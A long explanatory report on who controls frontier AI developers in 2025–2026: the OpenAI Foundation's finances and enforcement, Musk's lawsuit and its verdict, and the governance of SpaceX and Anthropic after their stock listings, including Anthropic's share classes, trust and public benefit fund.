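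A new grant maker has good reason to start slowly, because it needs people who can tell good projects from bad ones. But Not For Private Gain argues that Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, and that money for preparing society does the most good before AGI arrives. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last until about 2050.

Cash is another constraint. The Foundation's wealth is nearly all in OpenAI shares, and donors gave it only $4,433 in 2024. To spend $25 billion, it would have to sell shares or get money from the company. If it sold $25 billion of shares at the March 2026 price, its stake would fall from about 22% to about 19%. Selling shares to fund grants would leave it with fewer votes to defend its directors from removal, though it would keep its Class N shares.

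Some of the Foundation's spending may also help OpenAI. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a programme to help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic appear to have supported it with company money. If OpenAI would otherwise have paid for the programme, the Foundation saved its subsidiary the expense.

### Why tax law lets the Foundation keep control

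Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity under American tax law, the same category as most hospitals and universities, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. If it were a private foundation, it would have to spend about 5% of its investment assets each year, or more than $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. It would also face the 20% limit on business holdings and have to give up most of its votes in OpenAI.

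A charity usually qualifies as a public charity by getting at least a third of its support from the wider public, measured over five years. Dividends count towards its total support, but gains from selling shares do not. If the Foundation relies on this test, large dividends from OpenAI could one day endanger its status. This risk is not pressing while OpenAI spends far more than it earns.

### What a listing would change

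OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes. When it filed in June, it said some of the things it wanted to do would be easier as a private company, Eadicicco and Duffy reported.

A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. New investors would have no vote on appointing directors unless the Foundation agreed to give them one. Investors seem willing to accept such terms, since Anthropic raised record sums in November with a trust electing most of its board. Not For Private Gain still wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract would both survive a listing. Confirmation matters more for the contract, because the memorandum requires only that California's attorney general be notified of changes to it, and the list of acts that need the Foundation's consent does not mention it.

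The public would learn much more, including the directors' pay and shareholdings. It would probably also see the terms of the warrant, and perhaps those of the committee's approval right.

The Foundation could also sell shares easily, which would solve its cash problem. But a daily share price would make caution look expensive. If the committee halted a major model and OpenAI's value fell 10% from $1.25 trillion, the Foundation would lose about $27 billion on paper, more than it has promised to charity in total. Its directors could not lawfully weigh that loss, because the mission-only clause excludes the financial interests of all stockholders, including the Foundation. They would still see the price every day, as would employees with savings in the stock.

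## Who can enforce a nonprofit's mission, 2024 to 2026

The OpenAI Foundation's directors owe a fiduciary duty to its mission, but that duty means little unless someone can sue them for breaching it. In an ordinary company, shareholders can sue, and they have a reason to because they lose money when directors fail them. A nonprofit has no owners, and the law does not let the intended beneficiary of OpenAI's mission, all of humanity, sue.

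Standing is the right to bring a particular case. Courts limit who has standing to sue a charity, partly so that charities do not spend their donations fighting lawsuits from anyone who dislikes their decisions. Only a few people can therefore sue when a charity's directors do wrong, and some of them have little reason to.

### State attorneys general

An attorney general is a state's chief law officer, usually an elected politician. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, including OpenAI's nonprofit. California also has authority because its law covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in the state.

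A court can replace a charity's leadership if an attorney general sues and wins. Musk's *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026), a filing in his lawsuit against OpenAI, cites a 2018 case in which a California court removed the directors of the Wounded Warriors Support Group and appointed a receiver to run it.

OpenAI's October 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General makes the company easier to monitor. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice of a change to the company's mission, a change of control, a cut in the Foundation's Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days start only when the notice contains all the material facts. Members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter. The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes,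 and neither side can end the agreement alone.

After the notice, the attorney general alone decides whether to investigate or go to court. The memorandum sets no standard for judging a proposed change and no penalty for breaking the agreement. If OpenAI did miss its October 2026 deadline for a second Foundation-only director, he could take the matter to the San Francisco court or ignore it. He also kept some ability to reopen the recapitalization, because his promise not to object depends on whether OpenAI gave him complete and accurate information.

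The Foundation must repay the state's costs only for reviewing the changes on the 21-day list. The state pays for everything else, such as checking what the company told its safety committee about a dangerous test. State charity offices are small. Cindy Lott, Elizabeth Boris and colleagues, in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016), counted about 355 full-time staff across all the states.

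Scholars who doubt that attorneys general can supervise large charities give different reasons. Morgan Wahler's 2023 article *The Problem of Charitable Trust Enforcement*, which Musk's lawyers cite, calls the system insufficient and proposes reforms. In their study of Hershey, Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick were more worried about politics. When Hershey's trust tried to sell the chocolate company in 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, obtained an injunction by arguing that a sale would hurt the local community. The trustees abandoned the sale, and Sitkoff and Klick estimated that his intervention cost the trust roughly $850 million.

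California's memorandum gives some grounds for the same worry, because its most prominent points have little to do with a charity for all of humanity. It opens with the thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year that OpenAI brings to the state, and its first commitment is to keep both headquarters there.

Lucian Bebchuk, Oliver Hart and the other signatories of the April 2025 letter had more faith in attorneys general, since the letter asked them to stop OpenAI's conversion. Events partly proved the signatories right, because pressure from the two attorneys general helped keep the nonprofit in control. This is good evidence that attorneys general can review a big deal, even at a company of OpenAI's size, but little evidence that they can supervise decisions about AI safety, which the company makes every week and outsiders seldom hear about.

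An attorney general can also let a private person, called a relator, sue in the state's name. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, asked California's attorney general for this permission. The office refused in April 2025, writing that Musk appeared to want the charity's assets "for his own use", according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). Musk asked again, and in June the office replied that it had no legal basis to reconsider.

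### Donors, and Musk's lawsuit

That left Musk to sue as a donor. He had first sued in February 2024, withdrawn the case in June without explanation, and filed a new one in federal court that August. By November 2024 the new case contained 26 claims.

American law long kept donors from suing in most cases, on the theory that someone who gives money away has no further say in how it is used. An influential summary of trust law published in 1959 said that a donor could not sue to enforce a charitable trust. A California appeals court later let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, which had accepted money for a professorship in chest surgery but had not appointed a qualified person to it. The 2012 edition of the summary said that donors could sue.

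In a January 2026 ruling, published on FindLaw, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk had standing to sue OpenAI. OpenAI had objected that he gave his $38 million through intermediaries, mostly charitable funds run by the investment firms Vanguard and Fidelity, and so gave up any legal interest in it. The judge disagreed because he had advised the funds to pay OpenAI and they had done so. She wrote that ruling the other way would have made a large number of charitable gifts harder to enforce.

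Besides standing, a donor must show that the gift had a specific purpose, because money given for a charity's general use does not create a trust that the donor can enforce. Musk said he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it publish its technology openly, but OpenAI said he had attached none. In March 2025 the judge called the existence of a trust a "toss-up" and refused to freeze the conversion, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune at the time that a donor without a binding contract cannot control whether a nonprofit converts. Few donors have such a contract, and Musk's evidence was mainly emails.

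#### What Musk asked for

Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, Fortune reported. Two claims remained against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Microsoft faced a related claim that it had helped with the breach.

Musk wanted the court to:

- order the nonprofit and the company to keep OpenAI's founding commitments to safety and open research;
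- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both him and Brockman from their jobs at the company;
- make the two men give their shares and other personal gains to the charity;
- make Microsoft and others return whatever they had gained at the charity's expense;
- undo the conversion.

Musk asked for nothing for himself, which answered the objection California had raised a year earlier. His damages expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, about 3,500 times what he gave. His first request, in some ways bolder than the one for money, was for the court to keep authority over future product releases and share sales that affected the founding commitments. That would have made a federal judge a kind of permanent regulator of OpenAI.

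#### The verdict

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks and covered OpenAI's founding and Altman's dismissal in 2023. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Under the verdict form, that finding ended their deliberations, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Microsoft had helped (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026).

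The deadlines depended on the type of claim and when Musk sued each defendant. The dates in the last column come from International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

| Claim | Musk sued in | Time limit | Too late if the claim arose before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust (OpenAI, Altman, Brockman) | August 2024 | 3 years | August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment (the same defendants) | August 2024 | 2 years | August 2022 |
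| Helping with the breach (Microsoft) | November 2024 | 3 years | November 2021 |

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually, and that he could not have known how far it had gone until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had announced its for-profit arm in 2019, and that Altman had sent Musk the terms in August 2018. The jury was advisory, so the judge made the decision. *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, by Gold and Delouya, reports that she adopted the jury's finding the same day and said substantial evidence supported it.

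OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict substantive, not technical. It was substantive in that the jury rejected Musk's account of what he knew and when, but no court has decided whether OpenAI's founders wronged the charity. The time limit also makes it hard for donors to know when to sue a nonprofit that changes gradually, because they may have too little evidence of a breach at the first step and may be too late by the last.

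California's attorney general has more time to sue, because the state's Government Code allows ten years for claims over charitable assets. He could probably still challenge the 2019 transfer of OpenAI's intellectual property to its for-profit arm, but that seems unlikely because he agreed not to object to the recapitalization.

#### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk said he would appeal, but a party normally cannot appeal until the whole case is over. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, so that he could appeal at once. By mid-August she had not granted it and he had not filed an appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). His company xAI did file an appeal, but in a different case about trade secrets.

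The use of an advisory jury could matter if the appeal goes ahead. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. The appeal judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's own findings instead.

The claims still before the judge concern competition. Musk and xAI say that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals, for instance by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing them. OpenAI has counterclaims for unfair competition. In June she expressed doubts about Musk's claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI. In July she appointed another federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate the whole dispute. A settlement could end the case without a ruling on the nonprofit's mission.

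### Directors

Other than the attorney general, a charity's directors have the clearest right to sue to enforce its mission. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), a minority of a California college's trustees sued to stop the majority from turning it into a conventional medical school. The California Supreme Court allowed the suit because trustees are few and already responsible for the charity, so they are unlikely to harass it with lawsuits.

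Any of the Foundation's ten directors could presumably use this right. But a director usually has to persuade colleagues first, and nine of the ten also sit on the board of the company they would be accusing. Directors who leave lose the right to start a case. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that because Musk, a former director, was no longer affiliated with OpenAI, his standing had to come from an interest in its assets. The three directors who gave up their seats after dismissing Altman in November 2023 would have faced the same difficulty in challenging the recapitalization two years later. If they had sued before leaving, they could have continued, because the California Supreme Court ruled in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that a director who loses a seat during a case keeps the right to pursue it.

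### Shareholders in a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware PBCs, and different rules decide who can hold their directors to the public purpose.

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to anyone who would gain from the company's stated public benefit. Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit, the interests of the people the company affects and its public purpose, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

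At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% of the shares cost about $17 billion, so only the Foundation, Microsoft and the largest funds could sue without joining other shareholders. After a listing, a moderately rich individual could sue alone. Anthropic's shareholders have been in that position since November.

The law also protects directors well. A court treats a decision as lawful if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. Owning shares does not by itself count as a personal interest.

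At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must send its shareholders a statement of its goals for the public benefit, how it measures progress, and how well it has done. The board chooses both the goals and the measures, and the law does not require the company to publish the statement or have anyone check it. OpenAI promised California that it would publish a report on its mission at least once a year.

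Delaware created the PBC in 2013, and its courts first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on 29 July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026). By then, nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs had listed their shares or planned to, the law firm Weil noted.

The case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students. The company ran short of cash in 2025, and two of its lenders, which already owned about a quarter of its stock, provided money on terms that let them raise their stake to 85%. Other shareholders sued the independent directors who had approved the deal, arguing that the directors had not searched properly for a better offer.

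In an ordinary Delaware company, directors who sell control must seek the best price for shareholders. The judge decided that this duty does not fit a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must weigh two other interests as well. He dismissed the case because the shareholders had complained only about money. To show that the directors were badly informed, the shareholders had to allege failings on all three interests, but their complaint used the words "public benefit" once.

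Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm that defended OpenAI against Musk, warns that PBC status is not a "get out of jail free" card and that courts may still scrutinize a sale of control more closely. But it thinks the judge's reasoning suggests that directors could defend themselves by showing that they considered just one of the three interests. If so, a board that hardly thinks about the mission would get much the same legal protection as one that turns down a high bid to preserve it.

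The shareholders in *Drakes Landing* wanted a better price. A shareholder who sued a public benefit corporation (PBC) for putting profit ahead of its mission would be asking the court to make their own shares less valuable, and no Delaware court has ruled on such a case. A campaign group could buy $2 million of Anthropic's stock and try to bring one.

### The public

Everyone else can only try to persuade an attorney general to act. A citizen who thinks OpenAI has abandoned its mission can complain to either one, but both are free to do nothing. Persuasion has worked once, in the campaign against the December 2024 plan.

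Some of the complaints came from competitors. The Markup reported that Meta wrote to California's attorney general in December 2024, arguing that OpenAI's conversion would let startups get a nonprofit's tax advantages until they were ready to make money. Musk also owned a rival AI company, and Savitt called his lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Rivals can afford years of litigation and have a commercial reason to pay for it, but their motives make it easier for OpenAI to dismiss a complaint that might be sound.

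## SpaceX and Anthropic on the stock market, 2026

People who cannot sue OpenAI or elect its directors might hope to influence a frontier AI developer by buying its shares. Until 2026, the only frontier developers whose shares they could buy were large companies such as Alphabet and Meta, where AI was one business among several. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI in February, went public that year, followed by Anthropic. Investors who bought shares got a portion of any profits but almost no say in how either company is run.

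### Why they waited, and why they listed

Companies usually list when they need more money than private investors will provide, and the leading AI developers had not reached that point. OpenAI raised $122 billion privately in March 2026, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in its listing, which was then a record. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A private round under way in December 2025 valued the company at $300 billion (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025), and by June it was worth $965 billion.

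Staying private also let developers keep secrets. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, revealed to rivals how much computing the company had promised to buy and from whom. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, about 94 pages of the prospectus describe risks, including an AI accident so costly that no insurer would cover it. It is hard to tell how much the need to disclose such information delayed the listings.

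An ordinary listing would also have put founders' control at risk. Anthropic's founders owned about an eighth of the company, so with one vote per share, outsiders could have outvoted them. But Google had shown in 2004 that founders can sell shares and keep control, so this concern explains the terms of the 2026 listings better than their timing.

The cost of computing was probably the main reason to list. Anthropic had agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, more than three times the money it had, and it cannot cancel most of those contracts. Axios reported that SpaceX lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly as much as the $4.9 billion it lost in all of 2025. A listing opens a company to the widest range of investors and makes it easier for early backers and staff to sell their shares (Fiegerman, 2026). Anthropic's employees held an estimated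 $232 billion of its stock, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), and non-founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day.

Anthropic also benefited from going public after SpaceX. When a market index adds a newly listed company, the many funds that track the index buy its shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that investors would find Anthropic and OpenAI easier to handle after seeing new index membership rules applied to SpaceX.

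### Musk's control of SpaceX

Like Google and Meta, SpaceX gives its Class B shares ten votes each and its Class A shares, the kind sold to the public, one vote each. Musk held 85.1% of the votes through 93.6% of the Class B shares and 12.3% of the Class A shares, according to investingLive (2026). Those figures imply that he held about half of all the shares, more than the 42% reported in April. The difference probably comes from about 1.3 billion restricted shares, which he can already vote but must meet targets to keep.

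SpaceX can also issue 10 billion Class C shares, which have no votes, the Miami Herald reported. It could use them to raise money or pay staff without reducing Musk's share of the vote.

On the same figures, SpaceX would have to issue more than three new Class A shares for every existing share before he held less than half the votes. Even then, the separate Class B vote would let him choose most of the board.

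SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk unless he agrees. *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026) quotes a clause that requires a majority of the Class B votes to remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, were able to dismiss Sam Altman without asking any shareholder.

He could keep these powers with a much smaller stake. If Class B shares become Class A shares when sold, as at Google, he could sell about 93% of his Class B shares and still own half of the remaining Class B shares, a stake of about 3% of the company.

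#### Limits on suing

SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas in 2024. Shareholders with a claim against it must generally go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. They also give up the right to sue together in a class action or to combine their cases. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) described the terms as among the most comprehensive of their kind at any large newly listed company. SpaceX was the first major company to list under a new policy of the US securities regulator that permits mandatory arbitration.

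Suppose SpaceX misled investors about its AI business, and a saver lost $2,000 when the truth came out. A lawyer would cost more than the claim is worth. In a class action, thousands of savers could share that cost, as Alphabet's shareholders did when they won $350 million over the Google+ flaw. SpaceX's terms would require each saver to bring a separate case. The company warned investors that these terms could raise their costs and discourage claims.

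Since 2025, Texas law has also let listed companies refuse proposals from shareholders who own less than $1 million of stock and less than 3% of the votes. SpaceX is relying on the state's newer rules, according to Particle News. The pension plan that asked Alphabet and Meta for equal voting rights could probably meet the $1 million test, but most individual shareholders could not.

Fortune (2026) reported that a group of investors objected to these terms before the listing. Their letter also criticised SpaceX's use of an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder, which lets it operate without a mostly independent board or independent committees on pay and nominations. The investors knew of no other major American company that had combined so many protections for its chief executive. SpaceX's listing set a record despite the objections.

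#### What happened to xAI's public purpose

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024, about three months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. SpaceX therefore inherited no public-benefit duty when it acquired xAI, which had by then merged with the social network X.

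SpaceX did keep xAI's slogan. The company's mission, as Fortune (2026) quoted it, includes a wish to "understand the true nature of the universe".

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. They founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation in 2021. In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to have five trustees who own no Anthropic stock. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health and chairs the trust.

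The trust's power is its right to elect and remove directors. Anthropic phased in this right over time and as it raised more money, so early investors did not hand over the board all at once. The trust chose its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024. Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, followed. In April 2026 it chose Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and its appointees held four of the seven seats for the first time.

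That majority lasted only weeks. Kreps left in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to loops's forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). This left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Anthropic's rules at the time let the chief executive break a tie, so Amodei had the deciding vote for months.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's top lawyer, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He said it could not. Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they would need willing directors to remove a chief executive. Those directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests, which OpenAI's directors in 2023 did not have to do. These differences make a sudden dismissal less likely, but they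 make it harder for the trustees to act quickly if they think a model is dangerous.

The trust must also get advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. This gives it time to influence the board, but not a veto like the one OpenAI's safety committee has over releases.

### Anthropic's five share classes

Anthropic described five classes of share in its prospectus of 26 October 2026.

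| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One per share; 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
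| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The single Class F share was new in autumn 2026. It carries votes on mergers, shareholder proposals and the election of directors other than the trust's. It has about 1,004 votes for every 1,000 Class A votes, so issuing more Class A shares cannot reduce the founders' majority, whereas Musk's extra votes would eventually shrink as a percentage. The founders can also vote their own Class A shares, which brings their total above 50.1%.

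The founders decide by majority how to use the Class F share, and each has one vote regardless of the size of their stake. If they cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the way Class A shareholders vote, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Outside shareholders could then decide a vote, but only if founders who have worked together for years were seriously split.

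#### Amazon and Google

In 2024, after Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from its largest investors, Amazon and Google, TIME asked whether its structure could withstand pressure from them. The share classes largely remove the danger that the two companies will outvote the founders or the trust. Both hold Class N shares, which gain votes only when sold to an unrelated buyer. Even then, the founders would keep their 50.1%, and the new votes would dilute those of other Class A shareholders.

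Amazon and Google also have power as suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon on cloud computing, whether or not it uses all the capacity. It has promised another $31 billion to Microsoft and pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. With several suppliers, Anthropic is less exposed to any one of them than OpenAI was to Microsoft in 2023. But the bills are fixed, so if the board delayed a model by six months out of caution, Anthropic would lose the sales and still owe the money.

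### How Anthropic chooses its directors

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who gets to say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. Formally, the board does, so it matters who can fill each of its seven seats, and the listing changed that in the founders' favour.

| Who chooses the director | Seats in early October 2026 | Seats after the listing |
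|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4 | 3 |
| The trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee | 0 | 1 |
| Holders of ordinary voting shares | 2 | 3, decided by the founders' 50.1% |
| Private investors, through their own share class | 1 | 0 |

The seventh director is the important one. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust nominates this person but cannot appoint or remove them without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, already sits on the committee. Stock exchange rules normally require an independent nominating committee, but the trust's power over the board qualifies Anthropic for an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder.

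The trust can therefore be sure of only three of the seven votes. To replace a chief executive who insisted on releasing a model it thought unsafe, it would need the seventh director's vote. If that director sided with the founders, the trust could not replace that director without the committee's approval. If the seat was empty, the committee could keep it empty by refusing every nominee, and the board could split three to three. If the old tie-breaking rule still applied, the chief executive would normally decide, but a conflict of interest would surely rule him out in a vote on his own job.

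The founders cannot fill the seventh seat without the trust, so they too have only three certain votes. In DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, says the changes "watered down" the trust's authority but did not fundamentally change how Anthropic is governed. That seems fair for routine business, where the seventh director will probably be someone both sides like. In a serious dispute, however, the trust can no longer count on a majority.

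#### When founders leave

The founders' extra votes end if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row. After a 450-day transition, Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them.

Before that point, control could become very concentrated. Four of the seven founders must agree on how to use the Class F share, but if only three remained, two could direct 50.1% of the company's votes.

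Once the Class F share is gone, the trust would still elect most of the board, and Class A shareholders would elect the others. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the board would also split into three groups with three-year terms, so that only about a third of the seats came up for election each year. Companies once used such boards to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since moved to annual elections. The trust would be much stronger then than it is now, but the founders might not leave for decades. Mowshowitz expects them to leave well after the most dangerous stage of AI development.

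### Who can end the trust

The founders cannot take away the trust's power over the board with their 50.1% alone. Delaware law gives a class of shares its own vote on any change to a company's certificate that would harm that class's special rights, and the trust holds the only Class T share. Before the listing, the certificate also required the trust's consent to convert that share into ordinary stock.

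Another way to remove the trust is to dissolve it. According to NPR, this takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights. The trustees' consent does not appear to be necessary. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over, for example, a few months of extra safety tests. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help.

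The two accounts are consistent if the employees' Class E shares count in the shareholder vote. The founders' 50.1% presumably does not count in full, because if it did, the founders would have a majority without the employees.

The unanimity rule protects the trust because any one founder can block its dissolution, and a founder who thought the others were being reckless would have good reason to do so. But in an ordinary commercial dispute, where the founders are united against the trustees, the trust survives only if the employees or other voting shareholders support it.

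Earlier rules had given this power to investors. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement, but did not publish the threshold. Critics worried that Amazon and Google might reach it. Under the new rules, the risk comes from the people the trust is supposed to oversee rather than from outside investors.

Money may influence employees' votes less than their wealth suggests. Even if the $232 billion held by staff includes the founders' stakes, the rest averages about $17 million per employee, and OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how quickly employees can turn against their board. But Mowshowitz reports that Class E votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes have given up the most personal gain from a higher share price. They may still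 trust the founders more than five trustees they have never worked with.

### Arguments for and against the structure

Anthropic's main argument for founder control is that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A company that intends to give up profit for safety needs someone who can ignore investors when it does so, and Anthropic warned buyers that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests in the short, medium or long term. Supporters of founder control generally also argue that it lets companies plan for the long term. Requiring a majority of seven founders also protects better against one person's bad judgement than Musk's control of SpaceX does.

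Anthropic's structure also makes it hard to buy. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic told investors the founders' votes could make an unwanted merger or takeover more difficult. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the platform. Directors of a PBC such as Anthropic can consider who the buyer is. A developer worried about its models falling into the wrong hands has a stronger reason than most companies to want this freedom.

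Critics reply that the structure protects the founders' judgement whether or not it is good. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, has long opposed giving founders more votes than their financial stake would carry. The studies of dual-class companies give this some support, since the advantage of founder control tends to fade within a decade. At Anthropic in particular, the trust has few ways to stop the founders if they are the ones taking too much risk. They run the company, elect three directors and can probably block a fourth, and the trust cannot be dissolved without them.

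Which side is closer to right depends on whether the mission ever costs Anthropic much. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when public benefit becomes expensive. Mowshowitz, who wants AI development to slow down, thinks Anthropic's prospectus played down its willingness to pay for safety. He regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, because it has no direct role in deciding which models are safe.

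Investors do not seem to expect the test to come soon. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took calls from many investment managers before the listing, and few asked about its governance. He thinks the company will put safety ahead of money, which might put some of them off. Managers who expected the trust to sacrifice large profits would probably have asked more questions. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that they see Anthropic as an ordinary founder-controlled company.

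### What one share can decide

A buyer of an ordinary Class A share in either company gets one vote. The table shows how much it is worth.

| Decision | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Electing directors | A vote, but Musk can decide every seat | A vote on three of seven seats, which the founders decide unless they are deadlocked |
| Dismissing the chief executive | No say; Class B holders, mainly Musk, must approve | No direct say; the board decides |
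| Mergers and shareholder proposals | A vote, but Musk has 85.1% | A vote, but the founders have at least 50.1% |
| Ending the special control rights | No realistic way | A vote on dissolving the trust, if all seven founders want to |
| Legal action | Individual arbitration, without a jury | Holders of $2 million of shares can sue over the balance between profit and purpose |

SpaceX and Anthropic differ mostly in who holds the power that ordinary shareholders lack. At SpaceX, Elon Musk holds it and also has a very large financial stake. At Anthropic, the founders share it with trustees who have no financial stake in the company, though the founders have the stronger position.

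### The Public Benefit Fund

*Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, by Sultan and Shah, reports Anthropic's announcement on 18 October 2026 that 5% of its shares would go to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if shareholders approve. At the listing price, 5% was worth between $55 billion and $75 billion, depending on whether you count shares that Anthropic has yet to issue. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or help workers affected by AI. It is not allowed to use its shares for lobbying or political contributions.

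For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, the board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund. Anthropic had not published the baseline when it made the announcement, and the rule can be read in two ways. If each step is 50% above the last, a tenfold rise in value would bring five steps and let the board add 10% of the shares. If each step is half the baseline, the same rise would bring 18 steps and let it add 36%. The board can decline to add shares, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's warrant gives the foundation a right to more shares if the warrant's conditions are met.

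Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares will serve public purposes once the fund is added to pledges by its founders and staff. Most of that depends on personal promises. The founders own an eighth of the company and have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, which comes to about 10% of the company's shares. Roughly another 5% must come from employees' pledges and Anthropic's matching shares. About half of the employees take part in the matching scheme, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

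The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic's board decides what the fund does unless Anthropic sets up separate governance for it. The fund cannot vote the shares it holds, so it cannot influence the company. Putting shares into the fund costs other shareholders nothing at first, because Anthropic owns the fund and so still owns those shares. The public gains only when the fund gives the shares away or sells them and spends the money.

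The OpenAI Foundation is a very different kind of owner because it appoints the company's directors instead of answering to them, and two attorneys general can sue if it neglects its mission. The Foundation's board overlaps with the company's, which makes the difference smaller in practice, but the Foundation is a charity and its money cannot lawfully go back to shareholders.

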